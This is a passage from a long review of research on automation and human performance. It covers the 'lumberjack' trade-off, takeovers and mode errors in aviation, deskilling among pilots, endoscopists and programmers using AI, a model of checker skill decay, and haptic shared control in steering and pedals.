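The harm seemed to begin when the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared automation that selected actions with automation that did not, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. A plausible reason is that people better remember and understand what they have worked out for themselves. Someone who has only read a diagnosis and watched the response may not understand why the system is in its present state as well as someone who has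 been choosing the actions.

But only two of those six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from the Berlin group that helped write the meta-analysis. In one of them, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students used the same simulated life-support system as Bahner's participants. Some students handled faults unaided, and the others had one of three aids. The first only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third did both and then carried out the whole repair once the student had confirmed the plan.

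The aids improved performance and reduced workload. Students had trouble returning to manual control only with the most automated aid, which also carried out the repairs, so in this experiment the harm began one stage later than in the meta-analysis. Students had to approve each repair before this aid could start it, but approving plans did not prepare them to do the work. Students who carried out the listed actions themselves had no such trouble, even though the aid had chosen the actions.

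Manzey and colleagues describe two other experiments that support different conclusions. Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Bad information from either aid made the pilots' decisions worse than having no aid, and the harm was greater when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. This supports stopping automation short of choosing the action. Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People with the veto aid did better when the automation later failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the veto had a fixed time limit and practice effects were strong, so it is hard to attribute the benefit to the veto rule itself.

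Evidence from a combat task also favours leaving the last decision to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and under partial automation the pilot still controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. However, this result concerns monitoring speed, and a pilot who responds quickly to a signal may still fly badly after a failure.

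The meta-analysis does not support a simple rule that medium automation is best. It found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without risk. It recommends that people keep some part in choosing actions and carrying them out where a bad takeover would be serious, while acknowledging that this reduces the risk without removing it.

### The test in a nuclear control room

Fourteen of the 18 experiments included students, and only three included experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore looked for the lumberjack effect among professional operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system set to one of three degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close and the crews had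 to deal with it.

More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling the stuck valve, and their situation awareness score rose. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems. They had already argued, in an earlier reply to Kaber, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not test the hypothesis, which concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives bad guidance. In the experiment, a plant valve failed while the procedure system kept working, and a working aid might well help a crew manage a broken valve. This objection is strong, and it means the result provides little evidence about takeovers from failed automation. The result still has some value because operators of real plants also need to deal with equipment faults.

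Their criticism of the awareness score is also persuasive. The researchers asked operators how important various plant parameters were in the current situation. General knowledge of the plant would help an operator answer that a valve's position matters a great deal, even if the operator didn't know whether the valve was open. A crew that has to take over needs to know whether it is open.

The statistical argument is weaker on both sides. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, but failing to find an effect is not evidence that it exists. The researchers had no measure of routine performance, so they could not test whether gains in normal work came with worse performance when the automation failed. They asked operators whether they felt out of the loop, and the ratings moved in the direction the lumberjack hypothesis predicts. Wickens and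 colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight. But operators can feel detached from a process and still handle a fault well, so the ratings cannot settle a disagreement about performance.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect remains unproven in complex workplaces. The laboratory finding has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted among professional crews. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (2024), a presentation by Skraaning, outlines experiments closer to the disputed case. Individual operators in a simulator of a small modular reactor would face failures of the automation itself, including automatic systems that work against each other.

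### Taking over in the wrong mode

A person who takes over quickly may still misjudge how the controls will respond. Many automated systems have several modes, and the same input does different things in each. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the system's current mode. These errors become more likely as the number of modes grows, and even more likely when the system can change modes without a command from the operator.

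An error of this kind may have caused an Airbus A320 to crash on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. According to Endsley, the crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree path loses about 875 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have come down almost four times as fast as the crew intended. The autopilot would have been following its settings, so there would have been no failure to trigger an alarm.

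On Air France flight 447, the aircraft changed mode just as a pilot took over. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, with the captain resting and two co-pilots at the controls. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and one co-pilot announced almost immediately that he had the controls.

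The flight control computers had meanwhile switched from a mode Airbus calls normal law to one called alternate law. A stall occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. In normal law, the computers prevent this even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, but alternate law lacks that protection. The co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute of the first fault, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall.

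The warning then became misleading. As the aircraft fell, its measured forward speed dropped so low that the computers rejected the data the stall warning depended on, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the data became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

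This takeover was fast by the standard of most driving experiments, which measure how quickly a person takes control. The co-pilot took the stick within seconds, had full authority, and the aircraft responded to his inputs. The crew then failed to understand the situation or stabilise the aircraft. They may have lacked more than awareness, because the BEA also found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

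## How skills fade when a machine does the work

Nobody had trained the co-pilots of flight 447 to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, so they had no such skill to forget. Deskilling, in the strict sense, means losing a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. People also use the word for never acquiring a skill because the machine was already doing the work, and for losing the knowledge needed to judge what the machine produces.

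All of these could happen on a ship that finds its position by satellite. An officer who trained before satellites may have grown slow at working out the position from landmarks, which mainly weakens the link in the chain of control where a person must act in time. A younger officer who has only used the satellite display may be unable to do it at all, and so unable to check or replace a doubtful position, however much time there is. Both may have stopped estimating where the ship should be, so they have nothing to compare with a plausible but wrong position on the screen. This makes it harder for them to notice and judge an error, even while the automation is still running. In every case the last link, the ship's response to the helm, still works.

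### What people retain without practice

In an experiment by Ammons and colleagues (1958), 300 people learned to keep a model plane level and pointed straight ahead while disturbances pushed it off target. Half practised for one hour and half for eight. They took a second test between one day and two years later. Those tested after a year or more started worse than they had finished practice, but recovered in about 15 minutes.

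A short simulator session can restore a skill that took hours to build, but pilots may not have time to relearn it during an emergency. Flight 447's crew had less than five minutes, which would be too little for a pilot who needed 15 minutes to regain a feel for the controls.

Other skills fade faster. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of their position, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that a 1998 review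 by Arthur and colleagues found a similar pattern across many skills, with people losing skill at cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy faster than at physical ones.

One likely reason is that a tracking task continually shows the person what to correct. When the plane drifts left, the display shows the drift and the person corrects it. If someone forgets a step in a procedure, though, the panel may not show that it is missing, and later steps may depend on it. People also practise tracking corrections far more than any single step of a procedure, because they make dozens of corrections in a minute of tracking.

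US licensing rules reflect the difference. Casner and colleagues note that a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

### Pilots who mostly supervise

Airline pilots are supposed to follow what the autopilot does, and many sometimes switch it off. To test how well this preserves their flying skills, Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

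The pilots' hand control held up fairly well, although only two of them ever practised with all the automation off. Eleven practised at least sometimes with the autopilot off but the flight director on. A flight director calculates and displays the control movements needed to follow the route, so the pilot steers by hand but doesn't have to work out what to do from the instruments. Casner and colleagues concluded that this kind of practice probably does not maintain instrument-scanning skills. Pilots who practise this way are closely coupled to the aircraft, but they practise only the steering.

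Partial automation could also make flying harder. When pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions when steering by hand with the flight director and automatic thrust, compared with 2 of 32 when flying from the basic instruments without the flight director.

The pilots' cognitive skills had declined more. They had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally tracks the route and shows it on a map. All had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the beacon, so they remembered how to work the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

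The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and introduced three faults. In 47 of 48 cases the pilot remarked that something was wrong. But 12 of the 16 pilots followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters in the cockpit were working. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots slowed or climbed until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. The pilots noticed the errors but often misjudged them, as flight 447's crew did.

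An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their cognitive skills if they let their thoughts drift instead of actively following the automation. That may be true, but easily distracted pilots could also do badly in the simulator without having lost any skill.

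Most research on pilots' skills has a similar problem. In simulator tests by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), manual handling was related to how much the pilots had recently flown. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, and recent practice predicted their performance better than total experience or time since flight school did. Short-haul pilots did better than long-haul pilots, presumably because they land more often, but the two groups also flew aircraft of different weight classes. Pilots may also practise hand flying more because they enjoy it and are already good at it, and a weak performance may reflect limited initial training rather than forgetting.

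A proper trial would randomly assign pilots to rely on the automation or to fly by hand, test both groups without automation beforehand and at intervals afterwards, and record how much each pilot practised. It would have to run for months or years, and few airlines would agree to ban half their pilots from using the autopilot. Gan and Gan propose a more practical design for workplaces that are about to adopt a new tool. Every team would eventually get the tool, but in random order, so researchers could compare teams with and without it on the same date. Randomly assigning extra training as well would show whether training can replace the lost practice.

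### Endoscopists after working with AI

The closest thing to a field test of AI's effect on skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

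Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software's introduction and in the three months after, when it was on only some days. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

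Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

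With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the software helps and only the doctors' unaided skill had declined, this rate should have been higher than the earlier one. Either the doctors had become worse in a way the software could not make up for, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

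Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI left these doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it was off. That would be a change in effort, which might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation because the doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and were still doing hundreds of unaided examinations between them.

A Norwegian trial supports this possibility but doesn't prove it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that is more convenient than the adenoma rate but less well validated.

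| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software on, but after adjusting for differences between doctors, almost none of that gain remained once the software was removed. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a change in the odds of finding a polyp between a 24 per cent fall and a 12 per cent rise, so the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. All the doctors also went through the phases in the same order, so changes in their performance may have had causes other than the AI.

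Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the doctors' unaided work was measured, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results would fit an effect that disappears once doctors stop using AI. A Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, fits that explanation less well. One hospital put the software in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. But this study was not randomised either, and doctors could have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

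The Polish result is therefore a warning worth following up, but it does not yet show that AI deskills doctors. Even if the result holds, the loss of skill has to be weighed against the benefit when the software is on. In a cluster-randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted the software, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

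### Learners who have the answer on request

AI assistants make it possible to test, in an afternoon, a version of Bainbridge's concern about later generations who never acquire the manual skills.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to them that helps a program do several things at once. Half the participants had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and instructions to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

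The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin attribute the higher scores to the errors that people without AI ran into and had to resolve themselves. This is a concern for oversight, because programmers need to be able to find errors to judge an AI's code.

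The researchers watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six patterns. People scored between 65 and 86 per cent in three of these, which were asking only about concepts, asking for explanations along with the code, and having the AI write the code and then working to understand it. In the other three they scored between 24 and 39 per cent. People who delegated everything finished quickest, in about 20 minutes. Those who went back and forth with the AI to debug their code scored lowest and took longest, about 31 minutes. Their frequent exchanges with the AI did not prevent low scores, presumably because the AI did the diagnosis each time.

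These patterns don't show which way of using AI is best, because people chose their own, and those who asked conceptual questions may have been keener to learn. The experiment also covered only a single session with GPT-4o, a model that is now well out of date. It measured how much people learned in their first half hour with a library, not how much skill experienced programmers lose over years.

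Later studies found the same split between performance and learning. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 89 per cent on a coding assessment, while 26 without it scored 69 per cent. Two days later, 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 per cent of the other group. People who remember nothing of a program are poorly placed to notice when it goes wrong, although remembering code is not the same as understanding it. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found significant learning gains in programming courses only when students still had the AI during the test.

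Output figures will not reveal such a problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the available data on AI adoption mostly show people using skills they already have, and are much less informative about whether newcomers are forming them. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, tried to get around this limitation by studying the records of 10,419 competitive programmers, some of whom had qualified for contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with such contests admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding those who use it to replace practice, even though both groups could have produced the same program with AI.

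### Why a better checker can leave a weaker backup

An organisation that knows all this and plans sensibly might still let its people's skills run down. Gan and Gan explain why with a mathematical model in which staff and an automated checker look for errors together. The checker sometimes goes out of service, and the staff then have to find the errors alone.

The model uses the sensitivity measure d′ from signal detection theory. It assumes that the evidence from different sources is independent, in which case the squares of their sensitivities add up:

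d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

Gan and Gan set the baseline, which is what people without special training could detect, at 0.25. If staff may wrongly flag 5 per cent of correct work, the share of errors they catch is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. When the checker fails, its term drops to zero.

In this model, whose numbers are all illustrative, human skill decays by 15 per cent in each period unless practice or training renews it. Practice costs money because work done by hand is slower than automated work. The organisation foresees the decay, bears the full cost of every missed error and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost. The checker is out of service a fifth of the time on average, for about eight periods at a time.

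| Quality of the checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation stops practising, and its staff catch barely a fifth of errors on the day the checker fails. Evidence has diminishing returns, so if the checker already catches nearly everything, extra human skill prevents few errors while it is working, and failures are too rare to justify practising. Nobody in the model is complacent, and the choice is reasonable if only the long-run average matters, because the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of all errors, compared with 15 per cent for the one with the worst. During outages, though, it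 misses 41 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the one with the worst checker.

Gan and Gan conclude that keeping average costs down may call for a different amount of skill than guaranteeing a minimum detection rate during outages. They think whether the extra skill is worth paying for depends on the purpose of the minimum and how strict it is. Requiring organisations to catch at least half of errors during any outage would add nothing to the costs of the first two in the table and about 15 per cent to those of the third.

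To meet such a requirement, staff must have the necessary skill before the outage, because retraining them afterwards would be too late. If skill decays by 10 per cent a period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, people must start with about 1.37 times the skill they need (1/0.9³) to still have enough in the fourth period.

Besides relying on human skill, an organisation could keep a second checker, stop work until the first is repaired, or tell its staff to flag more. If the organisation with the best checker accepted false alarms on 20 per cent of correct work during an outage, instead of 5 per cent, its staff would catch 50.6 per cent of errors at the start, with no extra training.

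The result depends on people adding their own information while the checker is working. Skitka's students scored about what their aid would have scored alone, which suggests that people sometimes add very little. In that case, improving the checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable, and this reason for cutting practice would disappear. The model also assumes that everybody knows when the checker has failed. If it fails silently, people may go on trusting its results and could catch even fewer errors than the table shows. An organisation would most need to know how fast the skill of checking decays, but nobody has measured this in most jobs.

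### Practice, simulators and rules

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include hand flying in ordinary flights and training. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. The FAA also had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use automation stayed proficient without it.

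Binding rules also require practice, but of different skills. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the previous 90 days. This gives them regular practice in handling the aircraft, the skill pilots retain best anyway. Nuclear reactor operators must do more. To keep an active licence, they must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. They also take an operating test every year and rehearse specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

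In Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better with the three faults than those who did not. The training may have repeated a few familiar failures, which would teach pilots to recognise those and little else. Practising more varied failures may therefore be more helpful to pilots who can spot a fault but not diagnose it.

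Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that inexpensive computer-based simulators can maintain cognitive flying skills, which need the most frequent practice. In medicine, a 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training did. There is less support for a cheaper option, asking pilots to follow the automation more actively. Casner and colleagues recommend studying it, but they doubt whether people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

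Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules for people who check an AI's work. Checkers would do a minimum amount of checking without the tool, take regular tests without it, and return under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The tests could use errors planted in work that is otherwise known to be correct, and would have to count false alarms as well as misses. They would also need to be large. A test with 100 planted errors and 100 correct items could distinguish a well-prepared team from a poorly prepared one, but the 15 per cent of skill that staff in the model lose in one period without practice would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

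## Sharing a steering wheel or pedal through force

Practising without the machine helps people keep their skills, but only if someone sets time aside for it. With haptic shared control, the driver and a motor turn the steering wheel together, so the driver never has to stop steering. How much control the driver has depends largely on how hard the motor pushes.

### How two forces settle on one angle

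Sensors locate the car in its lane, and a planner works out a target angle for the steering wheel. In *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, Griffiths and Gillespie describe a simple planner that picks a point on the centre line 10 metres ahead and aims the front wheels at it. The controller compares the target angle with the actual one. The motor then applies a torque, or turning force, that grows with the difference, as a spring pulls harder the further it stretches.

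The driver feels this torque and can yield to it or resist. Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, model the contact between hand and wheel as a second spring. In a simplified version of their model, G is the stiffness of the guidance, D is the stiffness of the driver's arms and grip, and θ is the angle of the wheel. The wheel settles where the two torques cancel out:

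G × (target angle − θ) + D × (driver's angle − θ) = 0

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (G × target angle + D × driver's angle) / (G + D)

The wheel therefore ends up at an average of the software's calculated angle and the driver's intended angle, weighted by stiffness. This calculation leaves out the tyres' tendency to straighten the wheel.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software has not detected a cyclist ahead and its target wheel angle is 0 degrees, straight ahead. The driver aims for 12 degrees to steer round the cyclist and holds the wheel with a stiffness of 0.06 newton metres per degree.

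| Guidance | Stiffness (newton metres per degree) | Where the wheel settles | Torque the driver needs to hold it at 9 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.02 | 9 degrees | 0.18 newton metres |
| Strong | 0.18 | 3 degrees | 1.62 newton metres |

The driver can overrule the motor in both cases. But with strong guidance, the same movement turns the wheel only a third as far, and the driver has to notice this and push much harder before the car reaches the cyclist. Drivers can also stiffen their arms, so authority can shift from moment to moment without a switch. A driver with a very light grip leaves nearly all the steering to the motor.

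If the limit on the motor's torque is low enough, the driver can always overpower it, though not necessarily in time. In their simulator, Griffiths and Gillespie set the guidance to about 0.02 newton metres per degree and capped it at 0.82 newton metres, well within human strength. The resistance therefore stopped growing once the wheel was about 39 degrees from the target.

### Choosing the stiffness and when to change it

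Researchers often compare haptic shared control to riding a horse. The rider can direct the horse firmly with tight reins or loosen them and let it find its own way. The comparison leaves designers to decide how hard the system can push, what it can sense, and what happens when it and the driver try to steer in different directions. According to *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011), designers mostly choose the forces by trial and error.

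Zwaan (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses a controller with four separate settings:

- The path the software tries to follow, including how much it cuts corners.
- The share of the steering that the motor supplies along that path, which was 80 per cent in Zwaan's experiment.
- The strength of the corrections when the car leaves the path.
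- The stiffness with which the motor holds the wheel around its target angle.

Stronger corrections move the target angle further when the car is off its path, while greater stiffness leaves the target unchanged but makes it harder for the driver to hold the wheel away from it. In Zwaan's simulations, stiffness made no difference while driver and controller agreed on the angle. When they disagreed, greater stiffness moved the wheel towards the controller's angle. If the simulated driver stiffened too, the wheel went back to where it had been, but driver and controller pushed harder against each other.

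Stiffness can be fixed or change with the situation. Zwaan had 14 people drive with a low fixed stiffness, with a fixed stiffness three times as high, and with two adaptive versions that stiffened the wheel when the car was within two seconds of crossing a lane line. The high fixed stiffness produced larger opposing torques than the adaptive versions. In wide curves, drivers pushed against it 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for the other settings.

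The extra stiffness did not make the driving measurably safer. At their closest to the lane lines, drivers had more room with every kind of guidance than with manual driving, but high stiffness did no better than low. Zwaan suggests this is because the software's path cut corners more sharply than the drivers did, so holding them to it could not give them more room. Drivers also did not rate the adaptive versions significantly higher, although 14 people are too few to rule out a modest preference.

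In an emergency, it may be better to make the wheel easier to turn. Abbink and colleagues describe an experiment by Della Penna and others in which an obstacle suddenly appeared. The software reduced the stiffness around the steering angle that led straight into it. The stiffness could even become negative, so that the motor pushed the wheel further in the direction the driver had begun to turn. In the spring model, if G is −0.02 and D is 0.06, a driver who aims for 12 degrees gets 18. The driver chose the direction, and the motor helped turn the wheel that way. Drivers crashed less often than without support, used less force and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner.

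Software can also treat the driver's push on the wheel as a sign of intent. Ordinary lane-keeping guidance resists a lane change because its target is still the middle of the old lane. A system by Tsoi and colleagues, which Abbink and colleagues also describe, switches the target to the new lane once the driver pushes hard enough. This feels like nudging the car over a small hill, and using the turn signal reduces the resistance.

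Abbink and colleagues suggest that software could also learn each driver's preferences over time. If someone always resists the guidance on the inside of a bend, for example, the software might adjust the path it steers towards. This should reduce needless conflict, but the software would have to distinguish a preference from a bad habit. If it adapted to a driver who drifts towards the lane line when tired, it would remove the resistance that might have warned them.

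### The case for continuous contact

Abbink and colleagues see haptic shared control as a remedy for several of the problems that Bainbridge and others found in supervisory control. On a shared wheel, control can shift gradually as the driver grips harder or the motor applies less force, whereas a driver who takes over after a chime goes from no control to full control at once. The driver also continuously feels what the software is doing through the wheel, even while looking elsewhere.

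They also argue that force lets drivers use their reflexes. In the lecture slides *Haptic Shared Control*, Abbink puts the delay in responding to visual information at more than 200 milliseconds, whereas muscles can begin to resist or give way to a force sooner. The faster responses in the obstacle experiment support this part of the argument.

Contact with the wheel does not always keep the driver informed, because a driver can feel a disagreement with the software only when aiming for some angle of their own. In the spring model, a driver who relaxes completely has a stiffness near zero, so the wheel goes to the software's target and the driver feels almost no torque, whether the software is following the right line or the wrong one. The wheel also transmits forces from the road, so the driver needs to know how it would feel without the motor to tell which forces come from the guidance.

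Abbink and colleagues acknowledge having no proof that shared control helps people catch automation errors, stay aware of the situation or keep their skills. Most of the experiments they reviewed compared shared control with manual driving instead of full automation, and assumed that the guidance software was perfect. Four years later, *The effect of haptic support systems on driver performance* (Petermeijer, Abbink and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 70 experiments on haptic warnings and guidance. Only four looked at long-term effects, and none of these focused on complacency or loss of skill.

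### How much guidance improves ordinary driving

The short-term benefits have much better support. Petermeijer and colleagues found that all but two studies of guidance for keeping in lane or taking curves reported a statistically significant improvement. Guidance generally reduced mental workload too, although in four studies drivers used more physical force. Only ten of the 70 experiments took place in real vehicles.

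Griffiths and Gillespie measured how much attention guidance frees. Eleven people followed a winding road at 15 miles per hour in a simulator, with and without guidance. Guidance reduced their deviation from the centre line by 30 per cent. In another test, the screen was blank unless drivers pressed a key for a one-second glimpse, and they requested 29 per cent fewer glimpses with guidance. When they had to identify which of three speakers had played a tone, they responded only 18 milliseconds faster with guidance. But the road also had obstacles that the software could not detect, and in the basic test drivers hit 2.8 per cent of them with guidance and 0.57 per cent without it.

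Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, gave 24 people the harder task of driving a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along a lane 2.2 metres wide, which left 20 centimetres between the car and the cones on each side. They chose their own speed and tried to avoid the cones. Each person drove without guidance and with three kinds of guidance. Continuous guidance was always on, fade-out guidance disappeared at high speed, and bandwidth guidance started only when the software predicted that the car would soon be more than 20 centimetres off centre.

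| | By hand | Continuous | Fade-out | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.087 m | 0.074 m | 0.074 m | 0.086 m |
| Time outside the lane | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Workload as drivers rated it (0–100) | 48 | 33 | 33 | 42 |
| Average speed | 105.7 km/h | 113.3 km/h | 106.4 km/h | 108.3 km/h |

Continuous guidance brought the car only 1.3 centimetres closer to the centre on average, but it halved the time outside the lane. Bandwidth guidance left the average distance almost unchanged and nearly halved the time outside the lane, although it was inactive for 84 per cent of the drive. Staying 9 centimetres from the centre of this lane doesn't cause a collision, so time outside the lane is the more useful measure. By that measure, most of the benefit came from help near the edge. However, drivers found continuous guidance less work.

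In another experiment, described in Abbink's slides, 32 people drove in a simulator without guidance, with two strengths of continuous guidance and with two kinds of bandwidth guidance. The lane was 3.6 metres wide and the speed stayed at 100 km/h. Drivers averaged 0.23 metres from the lane centre without guidance, 0.16 metres with normal continuous guidance and 0.14 metres with continuous guidance twice as strong.

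These figures describe the driver and motor together, so they do not show how much the driver contributed. If drivers had let go of the wheel, the normal guidance would have kept the car an average of 0.29 metres from the centre, and the strong guidance 0.16 metres. Drivers therefore reduced the average error a great deal with the normal guidance, but by only about 1.4 centimetres with the strong guidance. Some people resisted the strong guidance, while others almost released the wheel. If an evaluation measured only the car's position, a driver who had nearly stopped steering could appear to be a very good one.

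### Pedals that push back

A haptic gas pedal applies the same idea to the distance from the car ahead. As the gap closes, the pedal pushes harder against the driver's foot or becomes stiffer. Nissan has sold such a system, Distance Control Assist, since about 2007.

A very stiff steering wheel amounts to automatic steering, because the motor can turn it in either direction. A gas pedal pushes back in only one direction, and the driver has to press it down to accelerate. Abbink and colleagues point out that a pedal too stiff to press would prevent the driver from accelerating, rather than drive the car automatically. The pedal's stiffness therefore sets how strongly the system can oppose the driver's attempts to go faster.

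*Study on Driver's Car Following Abilities Based on an Active Haptic Support Function* (2006) treats such a pedal as an extension of the driver. According to the paper, drivers get information earlier and more noticeably through the foot than through the eyes alone, especially when they are looking away from the road. The system also slowed the car automatically, so it combined a haptic signal with some direct control of speed.

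Results are less consistent for pedals than for steering. In one simulator test, 21 drivers with a haptic pedal followed the car ahead somewhat better and made fewer control movements. But Petermeijer and colleagues count two of four studies of car-following guidance as showing no improvement in performance. They also list one of those two among the studies that found an improvement, so only the other is a clear case of no improvement.

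*A Two-Dimensional Weighting Function for a Driver Assistance System* (de Winter, Mulder and colleagues, 2008) describes a simulator experiment with a force-feedback pedal. If the pedal responds only to the nearest car ahead, its force can jump suddenly when the driver changes lanes or another car cuts in. To make the force change more smoothly, the system calculated it from a weighted average of the cars ahead. A smoother force may be worth having for comfort, but an attentive driver who can see the car ahead may already know most of what the pedal conveys.

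### Driving faster because steering is easier

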